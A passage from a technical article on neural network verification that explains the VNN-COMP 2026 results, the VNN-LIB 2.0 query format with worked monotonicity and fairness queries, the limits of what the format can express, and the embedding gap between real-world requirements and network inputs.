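In earlier years the organisers also allowed small violations of the input constraints. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on every constraint, the query in the middle row would change from whether some $x$ between −1 and 1 gives an output of at least 1.00005 to whether some $x$ between −1.0001 and 1.0001 gives an output of at least 0.99995. The answer would change from no to yes.

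Tolerance on inputs is also harder to control than tolerance on outputs, because the network can amplify an input error. If the toy network multiplied its result by 1,000, an input 0.0001 out of range would raise the output by 0.1.

The organisers kept some tolerance on outputs to protect tools that find genuine counterexamples. Suppose a violation is an output greater than 1, and some input gives 1.00000001 in exact arithmetic. The nearest 32-bit number is 1, so ONNX Runtime finds no violation. Without the separate class, the tool would lose 150 points for a mathematically correct answer.

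Developers have to round carefully when inputs are checked exactly. If a query limits an input to at most 0.3, a tool has to return the largest 32-bit number below 0.3, because the nearest one is slightly too large.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't define a valid counterexample independently of any program. ONNX Runtime rounds too, and another version might give a different result in a borderline case. They also ran it on the processor of whichever machine each team had chosen, so two teams could in principle get different results for the same input.

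### Wrong answers in 2026

The organisers recorded 1,135 results in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. One new tool, Agate, produced 955 of them. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output, which made them invalid. Agate's other results fit this explanation, since the organisers credited it with 254 correct unsat answers and no correct sat answers. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

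NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one each. The published totals don't separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, so they are a poor measure of soundness.

Five tools, including PyRAT, had no incorrect results. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They mark an unsat answer as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a mistake that all tools share goes unnoticed. Two benchmarks are designed to expose such mistakes. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers, half of them satisfiable, into small networks. SoundnessBench includes queries with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. The organisers plan to explore scoring future competitions against known answers like these.

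## VNN-LIB 2.0: grammar, types and meaning

The VNN-LIB team released version 2.0 of the query format in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, rules for number types and a mathematical definition of what a query means, all of which version 1.0 lacked. A query now consists of the language version, declarations of one or more networks, and assertions that constrain the networks' inputs and outputs, in that order. The version number lets a tool report that it cannot read a file, instead of failing later on an unfamiliar line.

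Below its version line, the robustness query from the section on version 1.0 becomes:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.4) (<= X[0,0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.1) (<= X[0,1] 0.3)))
(assert (or  (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The constraints are the same as before, but `X` is now a single tensor with one row and two columns, and `X[0,1]` is its element in row 0 and column 1. An index has to give a position in every dimension, so `X[0]` would be an error. Users can index a pixel by its row and column without converting them to a single number. A 28 by 28 image needs one declaration instead of 784, but it still needs 1,568 comparisons for its lower and upper bounds because the language cannot constrain a whole tensor at once.

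The grammar also settles some details that each team used to decide in its own parser. `-1` is a valid number. An `and` needs at least two parts, so the one-part `and` that is common in older competition files is now an error.

### Network declarations

A declaration gives a network a name, and the user matches that name to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The declaration deliberately omits the network's architecture and the ONNX file's names for its inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues explain that developers often refactor or re-export a model, which can change its structure and names, and that nobody should have to rewrite the query as a result.

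A network can have several inputs and outputs, each with its own shape and number type. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a colour image and ten numbers of metadata, and returns a bounding box as four integers along with 1,000 class scores. The verifier matches the declared inputs to those in the ONNX file by order. If a network takes two camera images of the same shape and a new export swaps their order, the query still passes every check but constrains the wrong camera.

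Queries can also constrain values inside a network, such as the encoding that an encoder passes to a decoder. For the network $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ from the first section, a user could check that the two hidden neurons are never positive together:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,1])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

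(assert (> H[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[0,1] 0.0))
```

The query is unsat, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. The text in quotation marks is the name of a tensor inside the ONNX file. Unlike other queries, a query that refers to a hidden layer therefore depends on the file's internal names, and it will break if an export renames the tensor.

### The old workaround: merging networks

Suppose a network estimates a car's stopping distance from its speed, load and tyre wear. The estimate should never fall when the speed rises and the other two inputs stay the same. This property, *monotonicity*, is a *hyperproperty*, meaning it relates two or more runs of a network, so no single run can violate it.

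To check monotonicity under version 1.0, a user had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file, with six input numbers and two output numbers.

The verifier then checks a file that never runs in the car, and if the person who merged the copies connected an input wrongly, the proof applies to a different function. Merging also slows verification. When both copies receive inputs from the same region, the range of a neuron in one copy also holds for the same neuron in the other, but a merged file does not mark the two halves as identical.

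Other limits of version 1.0 led people to alter networks. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN checks whether the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its input. According to its designers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, they could not state a constraint that involved both input and output, so they added a connection that carries the input values through to the output. In version 2.0 an assertion can combine inputs and outputs. The designers of ml4acopf, a benchmark about electric power grids, built sine and cosine calculations into the network. They would still have to do this in version 2.0, which offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

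### A monotonicity query in full

To look for a violation of the stopping-distance property, the query declares the network and a copy of it, and describes two runs with outputs in the wrong order. After the version line, it reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,3])
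  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,0] 0.0) (<= C[0,0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.0) (<= A[0,1] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,2] 0.0) (<= A[0,2] 1.0)))

(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (== A[0,2] C[0,2]))

(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The first four assertions limit the speed to 50 metres per second, the load to 2 tonnes and the wear to a scale from 0 to 1. The next three order the speeds and make the load and wear the same in both runs. The last one describes the violation, in which the slower car gets the longer stopping distance. The query allows equal speeds, but these cannot produce a violation because the same network gives the same output for the same input.

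Suppose the trained network happens to compute

$$f(s, l, w) = 2s + l + 10w - \text{ReLU}(3s - 60),$$

where $s$ is the speed, $l$ the load and $w$ the wear. With no load or wear, it returns 40 metres for a speed of 20 and only 30 metres for a speed of 30. The query is therefore sat, with $A = (20, 0, 0)$ and $C = (30, 0, 0)$ as a counterexample. If the query limited both speeds to 20, the ReLU term would always be zero and the query would be unsat.

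To prove the query unsat, the verifier has to track how the two runs are related. With speeds up to 20, both outputs lie between 0 and 52, so separate bounds for each copy cannot rule out that $B$ is greater than $D$. The difference between the outputs is $D - B = 2(C_0 - A_0)$, where $A_0$ and $C_0$ are the two speeds. The query requires $C_0 \ge A_0$, so $B$ cannot exceed $D$. The developers of the verifier PyRAT attribute its ability to handle the new queries to methods of this kind, which preserve relations between values.

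### equal-to and isomorphic-to

The line `(equal-to f)` requires the user to supply the same model file for both declarations. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. The inputs of the two declarations must also match in shape and number type, and so must the outputs.

A second form, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A query could check whether their outputs ever differ by more than a given amount on some region of inputs. Both forms let a verifier reuse information about one network when analysing the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, though they report no measurements.

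Neither form may refer to a network that contains such a line, so a third copy of `f` has to refer to `f`, not to `f_copy`. This rule prevents circular references without reducing expressive power, because two networks that are both equal to `f` are equal to each other.

### Network theories

These declarations all use ONNX concepts, such as `float32`, that VNN-LIB does not define. ONNX keeps changing, so a standard written for one version of it would soon be out of date.

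Roy and colleagues solve this by listing exactly what VNN-LIB needs from a model format. They call this list a *network theory*. Filling it in for a particular format gives a complete definition of VNN-LIB for that format.

| What the format must supply | For ONNX | Use in a query |
|---|---|---|
| Number types and the values in each | `float32`, `int32` and others | Types of inputs and outputs |
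| Tensors | ONNX tensor objects | Values in a counterexample |
| Models, with the types of their inputs and outputs | `.onnx` files | The file that the user supplies for each declared network |
| References to values inside a model | Names of tensors | `declare-hidden` |
| A test of whether two models have the same structure | Same graph, possibly different weights | `isomorphic-to` |
| The function that each model computes | No formal definition yet | The values of hidden layers and outputs |
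| Arithmetic and comparisons for each number type | Floating-point or integer rules | Assertions |

In practice, each ONNX opset corresponds to its own network theory. If a future opset adds a floating-point type, the first row has to change, but the grammar and the definition of a query stay the same. The list would work equally well for another model format, such as PyTorch's.

This keeps the text of the standard and of existing queries unchanged, but verdicts can still change. After ONNX's correction to the attention operator, for example, a property of some models could change from false to true with the same query and the same model file. The table also shows that VNN-LIB 2.0 defines precisely what a query means *given* the function that the model computes, but ONNX still relies on prose descriptions to define that function.

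### The meaning of a query

A verifier receives a query and a set of models $M$, one for each declared network. Let $N$ stand for the network declarations and $A$ for the assertions. The query asks whether the following is true:

$$\exists X:\ \bigwedge_{a \in A} \; a \text{ is true under } \Delta(N, M, X).$$

$X$ assigns a tensor to every declared input. $\Delta(N, M, X)$ is the table of these inputs and every hidden value and output that the models compute from them. The large $\wedge$ means "and" over all assertions. In words, the question is whether, given the models, some assignment of inputs makes all the assertions true.

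For the stopping-distance query, $M$ supplies one file for both `f` and `f_copy`. If $X$ sets $A$ to $(20, 0, 0)$ and $C$ to $(30, 0, 0)$, then $\Delta$ adds $B = 40$ and $D = 30$. All eight assertions are true, so the query is satisfiable. The answer includes only the inputs, since anyone can compute the other values from the models. VNN-COMP's practice of discarding the outputs that a tool reports fits this definition.

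Under this formula, $X$ ranges only over tensors of 32-bit numbers when a query has `float32` inputs, so a point that 32-bit numbers cannot represent is not a counterexample. Version 1.0 left open whether such a point counted. The network theory must define what a constant such as 0.3 stands for, because no 32-bit number equals it exactly.

A query that compares floating-point values can miss a failure if one of them is NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for results such as infinity minus infinity. Under the usual floating-point rules, every comparison with NaN is false except `!=`. If the stopping-distance network returned NaN, both `B > D` and `B <= D` would be false, so the property would fail but the query would not find the failure. An `or` that adds `(!= B[0,0] B[0,0])` and the same test for `D` would catch this case, since NaN is the only value that differs from itself.

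### Number types and the real type

Both sides of a comparison must have the same number type, and so must all parts of a sum or product. VNN-LIB 2.0 never converts between types, even when the conversion would be safe, such as from 16-bit to 32-bit floating point. A constant takes its type from the variables around it, so `(>= X[0,0] 0.5)` is valid if `X` has type `float32` but an error if it has type `int32`. A comparison between two constants, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is also an error because there is no variable to determine their type.

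The rules also apply to the files the user supplies. The faulty model from the section on ONNX, which returned nine numbers instead of three, does not match a declared output of shape `[1,3]`, so the query has no meaning for it.

Strict typing limits one of the new features. `isomorphic-to` allows two networks to have different number types, presumably so that users can compare a network with a lower-precision version of itself. But if one network takes `float32` inputs and the other `float16`, users cannot assert that the two inputs are equal, because `==` needs the same type on both sides.

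Users can avoid this by writing a *real-valued query*, in which every variable has the type `real`. The verifier then treats each model as a function on real numbers, so only the shapes have to match those in the ONNX file, not the number types.

The `real` type exists mainly to accommodate the many verifiers that ignore rounding, rather than to prevent type errors. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare all of these tools non-compliant or hide the problem, so they left the decision to whoever writes the query. That person can choose `float32` to ask about the numbers the computer uses, or `real` to permit real-valued reasoning and accept that the verdict may not carry over exactly to the running network.

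This seems a sensible compromise, since a reader can now tell from the query which question its author asked. But the reader can't tell from the type how a tool reached its answer. A verifier that ignores rounding in a `float32` query would violate the standard, but the user would see the same "unsat" as from a tool that accounts for rounding.

### What the Agda mechanisation checks

Roy and colleagues also wrote the language's grammar, type rules and meaning in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which is a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people. Agda accepts a function only if it covers every possible case and always finishes. The definition of meaning must therefore give a result for every query that passes the type rules and cannot rely on a variable or type that those rules leave undefined. These checks catch gaps that are easy to miss in a written standard.

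Later proofs can use these definitions to show, for example, that a program that simplifies queries never changes their answers, or that a compiler translates a high-level specification correctly. The mechanisation doesn't contain such proofs for existing verifiers. It takes the network theory as given, so it cannot reveal a mistake or ambiguity in ONNX. It also cannot check whether a query expresses what its author wanted.

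Agda does not check the published text either. The example of `equal-to` names a network `f-copy`, although the paper's grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names. Most developers will use the official parser, which is a separate C++ program. Roy and colleagues say it complies with the grammar and type rules but don't report a proof.

### Fragments, command line and parsers

Few verifiers will support the whole language immediately, so the standard names fragments of it, as SMT-LIB does with QF_LRA. It also defines a command-line interface through which other programs can start a verifier and check what it supports. If a verifier reports that it accepts only queries about a single network, for example, a program can avoid sending it a monotonicity query. Developers can therefore adopt version 2.0 without supporting several networks, hidden layers or products of variables.

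Daggitt describes three steps for upgrading a verifier: adding the official parsing library, changing the code that processes the property, and supporting the new command line. He planned to send out a team of students in early 2026 to offer help. The library is available for C++, Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues also mention a parser for OCaml.

VNN-LIB's Python package reads a query, checks its types, and can then rewrite it into simpler forms. One rewriting step produces *disjunctive normal form*, the list of alternatives that competition files already used under version 1.0. This form suits most verifiers but can become very large. A query with ten independent two-way choices, for example, can turn into 1,024 alternatives. The package can also convert a query to the format from earlier competitions, which is a quick way to let an older verifier read the new files. The package's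 version numbers do not match the language's, so releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0 and release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0.

### Adoption in VNN-COMP 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions of the format. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, had six more. Four of these existed only in version 2.0, with 50 instances each, or about 5.5% of the 3,618 instances in total. The rest did not need version 2.0, so we can learn little from them about how well tools handle its new features.

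Ladner and colleagues publish results for these four benchmarks but do not describe them. Judging by their names, the benchmarks involve products of variables in a cruise-control system, pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, and a network with several kinds of input. Six of the thirteen tools solved at least one instance. Each entry below gives the number of unsat answers, then the number of sat answers.

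| Tool | Non-linear cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Multimodal smart turn | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 + 16 | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 200 |
| Vibecheck | 32 + 17 | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 32 + 17 | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | none | 139 |
| CORA | none | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | none | 79 |
| NNV | 18 + 1 | none | 0 + 50 | none | 69 |
| n2v | 23 + 16 | none | none | none | 39 |

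α,β-CROWN solved everything, which is impressive for the first year of a new format. But every monotonicity instance had a counterexample, and so did every smart-turn instance. Finding two inputs with outputs in the wrong order is usually much easier than proving that no such pair exists. Among these four benchmarks, only the isomorphic one seems to have tested whether tools can prove something about two networks together, and there the tools differed more.

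In the cruise-control column, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have verified at least one instance for which another tool returned a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. The extra counterexamples must have relied on the tolerance that the competition's rules allow, so they did not count against α,β-CROWN.

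Ladner and colleagues do not list which tools fell back to the version 1.0 files. SobolBox's developer says it reads version 1.0 specifications. The six tools in the table must have read version 2.0 at least for these benchmarks, which had no version 1.0 files. Agate's developer followed the older practice of writing a separate parser, and as usual with such parsers, it supported only part of the language. It did not yet accept version 2.0's strict inequalities, so it could not have read the last line of the stopping-distance query.

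Supporting the richer language may take less work than it once did. Vibecheck's developers built the tool over two months with an AI coding agent, and it solved 187 of the 200 instances. The competition did not use the standard command line in 2026, but its organisers plan to introduce it in 2027.

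## Which properties the query format can and cannot express

The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 is small. Assertions can use "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Verification is also limited by what verifiers can solve and what people can define precisely.

The properties that are easiest to write are not always the easiest to verify. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of 45 local robustness queries, which are the easiest kind to write. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the instances. By contrast, the best tool settled 68 of the 69 instances of ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark that uses sines and cosines, which the grammar lacks.

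### Regions and pairs of runs

A query can express a union of boxes by joining sets of bounds with "or". It can also express curved regions by multiplying variables. For example, if a network predicts a drone's position $(x, y)$ relative to a pole, the constraint $x \cdot x + y \cdot y < 25$ limits the query to predicted positions less than 5 metres from the pole. Fewer tools can solve queries with such products, as the results for the non-linear cruise-control benchmark showed.

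A query can express some kinds of fairness by declaring the same network twice. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes a network as fair if it does not take sensitive features into account when assigning credit or jobs. The query describes two applicants who differ only in the sensitive feature, and the verifier checks whether the network can approve one and reject the other. An unsat result means this cannot happen for any such pair within the stated ranges. It doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, because a network that relies on a postcode correlated with the sensitive feature would also pass.

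This property is *global*, meaning it does not depend on a reference input. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) argue for global properties because local robustness gives no guarantee for inputs far from known data, and a network will very likely encounter such inputs in use.

Global robustness is easy to write, but every useful classifier violates its simplest version, which requires any two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ to get the same class. Somewhere on the line between a cat image and a dog image the decision changes, and two almost identical images on either side of that point get different classes. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker property, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates changes of class near the decision boundary.

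Confidence usually means the softmax value $e^{y_0} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$, and the grammar has no exponentials. But if this value is at least 0.9, then $y_0$ exceeds every other score by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$. The query can therefore require a lead of 2.19 in the first run and a different class in the second. An unsat answer means the property holds for every input that the network classifies with at least 90% confidence. A sat answer is less conclusive, since with ten classes a lead of 2.2 over each of the others gives a confidence of only about 50%.

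Global queries are harder for verifiers because the input ranges are wide, but they are feasible for small networks. The cersyve benchmark checks safety conditions over the entire state space of control tasks with two to six inputs, and three tools solved all 12 instances. By contrast, a global query about pairs of images has more than a thousand inputs, each with its full range.

### Properties that need rewriting

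Several common operations are missing from the grammar, but users can often remove them with some algebra.

| Wanted | Encoding | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert a - b \rvert \le 0.1$ | $a - b \le 0.1$ and $b - a \le 0.1$ | None |
| Euclidean distance at most $r$ | Sum of squared differences at most $r^2$ | The tool must handle products |
| Sum of absolute differences at most $r$ | One inequality for each combination of signs | $2^n$ inequalities for $n$ inputs |
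| $d / v \ge 2$ | $d \ge 2v$ | Only if $v$ is positive |
| $e^y \ge 5$ | $y \ge \ln 5 \approx 1.609$ | Someone must round the constant safely |

These encodings are exact for real numbers. In a `float32` query, the arithmetic inside the assertions also rounds, so two mathematically equivalent forms can give different results in borderline cases.

The third row is impractical for an image. In SMT-LIB, the user would introduce an extra unknown for each absolute value, but VNN-LIB 2.0 has no free variables. There is a way round this, because a query searches over the inputs of *every* declared network. The user can declare an extra network just for its inputs. For a network with an input `X` of two numbers and the reference point (0.5, 0.2), the extra lines are:

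```
(declare-network helper
  (declare-input  T float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output U float32 [1,2]))

(assert (and (>= T[0,0] (- X[0,0] 0.5)) (>= T[0,0] (- 0.5 X[0,0]))))
(assert (and (>= T[0,1] (- X[0,1] 0.2)) (>= T[0,1] (- 0.2 X[0,1]))))
(assert (<= (+ T[0,0] T[0,1]) 0.1))
```

Each element of `T` is at least as large as one absolute difference, so the last line limits the sum of those differences to 0.1. The user supplies any small ONNX file with the right shapes, such as one that returns its input. For 784 pixels, this encoding takes 1,569 comparisons instead of $2^{784}$.

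A helper network can also supply a missing function. A condition such as $e^a + e^b \le 5$ has no exact polynomial form, but ONNX has an exponential operator, so the user can put that operator in a separate file and equate its inputs with $a$ and $b$. Under version 2.0, the designers of ml4acopf could likewise keep their sines and cosines in a separate file and leave the prediction network unchanged. However, tools may not be able to solve such a query. A verifier that computes bounds for the two networks separately loses the connection between them, so a single merged file may still be easier to verify.

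### Outputs with different number types

Engineers often shrink a network by storing its numbers at lower precision, then want to know whether the smaller version still agrees with the original. Suppose both versions take `float32` inputs, but the original returns `float32` scores and the smaller one returns `float16` scores. The type rules forbid comparing scores from the two networks, so a query cannot express the condition that two scores differ by more than 0.1.

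The query format can still express whether the two networks ever classify an input differently. Each network assigns class 0 if its own score for class 0 is higher than its score for class 1, so each comparison involves only one network and therefore one type.

To express the difference in scores, the user can declare everything as `real`. The verifier then accounts for the small network's less precise weights but may leave out the rounding in its sums, which is part of what the user wanted to check. Alternatively, the user can keep the rounding by adding a conversion step to the small network's ONNX file, but this changes the file.

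### "For every state there is a safe action"

Suppose a network $f(s, a)$ predicts how far a car will be from the kerb, given its state $s$ and a steering angle $a$. A designer wants to know that the car is never trapped:

$$\forall s\; \exists a:\; f(s, a) \ge 1.$$

A violation is a state in which *every* angle brings the car too close, $\exists s\, \forall a: f(s, a) < 1$. A query can express "there is an $s$" but not "for every $a$". If the designer makes both $s$ and $a$ inputs, the verifier searches for a single state and a single angle that bring the car too close, and will probably find them immediately.

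Missing syntax is only part of the difficulty. Anyone can check an ordinary counterexample by running the network once, but checking a trapped state requires a proof about infinitely many angles. According to an earlier version of the documentation for Vehicle, a high-level specification language that compiles to queries, both verification and training tools have a hard constraint that a property may not combine a "for all" and a "there exists" that both range over infinite sets.

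The format can express a quantifier over a finite set, since a compiler can write out the cases. The designer could pick eleven angles, declare eleven copies of the network with the same state, one for each angle, and ask whether all eleven predictions can fall below 1 at once. An unsat result proves the original property, because at least one of the eleven angles works for every state. A sat result leaves the property open, because an angle between two of the chosen ones might work.

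Another option is to supply a controller $g$ that picks the angle, and prove $f(s, g(s)) \ge 1$ for every $s$. This is stronger than the original property and needs only one "for all". If the car will use that controller anyway, it is also the more relevant property to prove.

### Probabilities and averages

A query checks whether a violation exists, so a network that fails on one input in a billion gets the same result as one that fails on half of them. Because the format cannot state how likely each input is, it cannot express a second common notion of fairness, that two groups should have equal approval rates, even though the version about pairs of applicants is easy to write.

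An ordinary verifier can still help bound a probability. Suppose the input $x$ to the toy network that outputs $|x|$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and we want the probability that the output is at most 0.7. We run two queries on each small interval of inputs, one for an output above 0.7 and one for an output of at most 0.7. The whole interval is safe if the first query is unsat, and unsafe if the second is unsat.

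With four equal intervals, the middle two are safe and the outer two are mixed, so the probability lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the outer intervals shows that everything beyond 0.75 on either side is unsafe, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.75, and the true value is 0.7. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a five-input network, halving each input's range twice gives 1,024 boxes.

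Specialised tools use better methods to split the problem into pieces. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, uses them to build regression trees that divide the input space, and refines the pieces in an order that depends on their probability. It produces a guaranteed range for the probability of safety. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits cases on the values that enter the network's neurons, as many ordinary verifiers do.

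Some verification tools need a probability distribution as input and return a range rather than sat or unsat, so VNN-COMP cannot compare them on such problems. For larger networks, NNV offers a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, but the format has no verdict between "unsat" and "unknown" for reporting such a result.

### Realistic images and generated text

The query format also cannot express "the network recognises every realistic image of a pedestrian", in this case because nobody has a precise definition of a realistic image. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* points out that someone who could formalise such a task would probably not need a neural network for it.

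The usual substitute is a union of small boxes around the images in a dataset. VNN-LIB can express this in principle, but a single query for 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels would need about 94 million comparisons just for the bounds. In practice people write one query per image. Cordeiro and colleagues want specification languages that can refer to a dataset directly, which would avoid such long queries.

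Boxes around the training photographs leave gaps between them. A new photograph of a pedestrian usually falls in one of these gaps, because it differs from every training photograph by far more than the tiny changes that can fool a classifier. Boxes large enough to include new photographs will also include images that the network gets wrong, so the property fails and the result shows little about realistic images.

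All three limits apply to generated text. A declared output has a fixed shape, but a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice becomes part of the next input. A query could cover the first ten tokens with ten copies of the model, but to connect each copy to the next, it would need a case for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, at every step. No finite query of this kind covers answers of every length. Even for ten tokens, there is no agreed way to translate "does not give dangerous advice" into inequalities.

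### Building the property into the network

Some benchmarks partly address the problem of realistic inputs by using another program to produce the images instead of describing them in the query.

The **distribution-shift** benchmark concerns a classifier of handwritten digits and a distortion called shear, which slants the digit. A generative network produces the distorted image and feeds it to the classifier. The combined network takes 792 numbers, presumably the 784 pixels of the original image and eight numbers that control the distortion. The query fixes the image and lets the control numbers vary within a small region. An unsat answer means the classifier is correct on every image the generator can produce from that region. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

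The advantage is that pixels move together, as they do in a slanted digit. A box around all the slanted versions would also contain many images that look like noise. The disadvantage is that the guarantee depends on the generator. The proof does not cover kinds of slant the generator never produces, and a counterexample may not matter if the generator sometimes produces unnatural images. The verifier can't detect either problem, because it treats the generator as part of the function.

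**MetaRoom** uses a dense three-dimensional map of a room to calculate the image a robot's camera would record from any position. For a small camera movement, it finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes and uses these as the bounds in an ordinary query with 5,376 inputs. The classifier must give the same label for every image within the bounds. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

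This encoding leaves the classifier's file unchanged and doesn't depend on a learned generator, but it loses the relation between pixels. Suppose that as the camera moves, one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 while another darkens from 1 to 0, so their sum is always 1. The bounds allow both pixels to be 1 at once, which no camera position produces. A proof still covers the real movement, provided the map and the bounds are right, but the six counterexamples do not show that any camera movement causes a misclassification.

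The looseness probably also explains why the movements in the benchmark are so small, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre), which is far less than the vibration of any real robot. The high success rate therefore shows that tools can solve the queries, but not that the classifiers are robust to ordinary motion.

In version 2.0, the distribution-shift benchmark could declare the generator and the classifier separately and equate 784 pairs of pixels. This would keep the deployed classifier in its own file, but tools would have to recognise that the equations only connect one network to the other.

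Other workarounds change the network as well as the file. Part of the NN4Sys benchmark comes from a database index that uses a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this switch, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with a single larger network trained to do the same job. Proofs about the new network do not apply to the original tree.

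### Should the language grow?

People who work on these tools disagree about what to improve first. Johnson (2025), who helps organise VNN-COMP, asks in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* whether a decade of progress on larger networks, more kinds of tasks and case studies from autonomy to medicine has been useful. Roy and colleagues cite the paper among those that set out the shortcomings of VNN-LIB 1.0. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Talking with Verifiers* that the restriction to low-level constraints on raw inputs and outputs significantly hinders adoption, because people in most fields state their requirements in terms of meaning.

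The arguments for a small language are speed and comparability. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general software verifiers, which accept properties written as ordinary code. They solved less than 10% of the whole-network instances, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the software verifiers also modelled floating-point arithmetic and some of the VGGNet16 queries change only a single pixel, but the difference is still very large. Much of the specialised tools' speed comes from the query format being fixed in advance.

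Each addition to the language also leaves fewer tools to compare. Eleven tools correctly solved at least half of the ordinary ACAS Xu instances, while only two solved any of the instances with several kinds of input. That may change quickly, since 2026 was the new format's first year.

Elboher and colleagues work on generating specifications automatically, which would keep the query language small and add a more convenient layer above it. This seems the better approach for absolute values, distances and fairness, which a program can rewrite in the query language. It cannot handle probabilities or a continuous "for every state there is a safe action" property, because the query language has no equivalent query.

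Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives of networks, which measure how fast an output changes with an input. The stopping-distance network from the previous section has a derivative of 2 with respect to speed below 20 metres per second and −1 above it. A query could find the fault by searching for a single point where the derivative is negative, without a second copy of the network. The answer would still be sat or unsat, so derivatives would fit the existing format and competition. Probabilistic properties probably need a separate format that can specify the distribution and allow a numerical range as the answer.

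## The gap between real-world quantities and network inputs

A query constrains the numbers that enter and leave a network, but engineers state requirements about feet, sentences or pedestrians. Someone has to translate those requirements into constraints on the numbers, and if the translation is wrong, a correct proof may not show that the network meets the original requirement.

### The three lemmas

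*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion with two functions. Real situations belong to the *problem space* $\mathcal{P}$, and meaningful answers to the *result space* $\mathcal{R}$. The *embedding function* $e: \mathcal{P} \to \mathbb{R}^m$ turns a situation into the network's input, a vector in the *input space*. The *unembedding function* $u: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathcal{R}$ turns the network's output into an answer. The surrounding program $s$ uses the full solution $u \circ f \circ e$, which applies $e$, then the network $f$, then $u$.

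Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position across the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Here $e$ maps readings from −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1, and $u$ does nothing. A proof about the whole program splits into three lemmas:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))\\
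&(2)\quad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)\\
&(3)\quad \Xi(f)
\end{aligned}$$

$\Psi$ is the system property that the car never leaves the road. $\Phi$ is a property of the controller, stated in metres. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. $\Xi$ is the same condition stated in terms of the network's inputs. If both inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then the output, plus 16 times the first input, minus 8 times the second, must lie between 2.75 and 5.25.

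The verifier proves only lemma 3. Lemma 1 is an ordinary proof about a car and the wind. Lemma 2 connects lemmas 1 and 3. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to prove lemma 2. Verifiers cannot handle arbitrary computations inside $e$ and $u$. Interactive theorem provers can, but the user would have to write out $\Xi$ by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs.

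### Property 1 in feet and in network inputs

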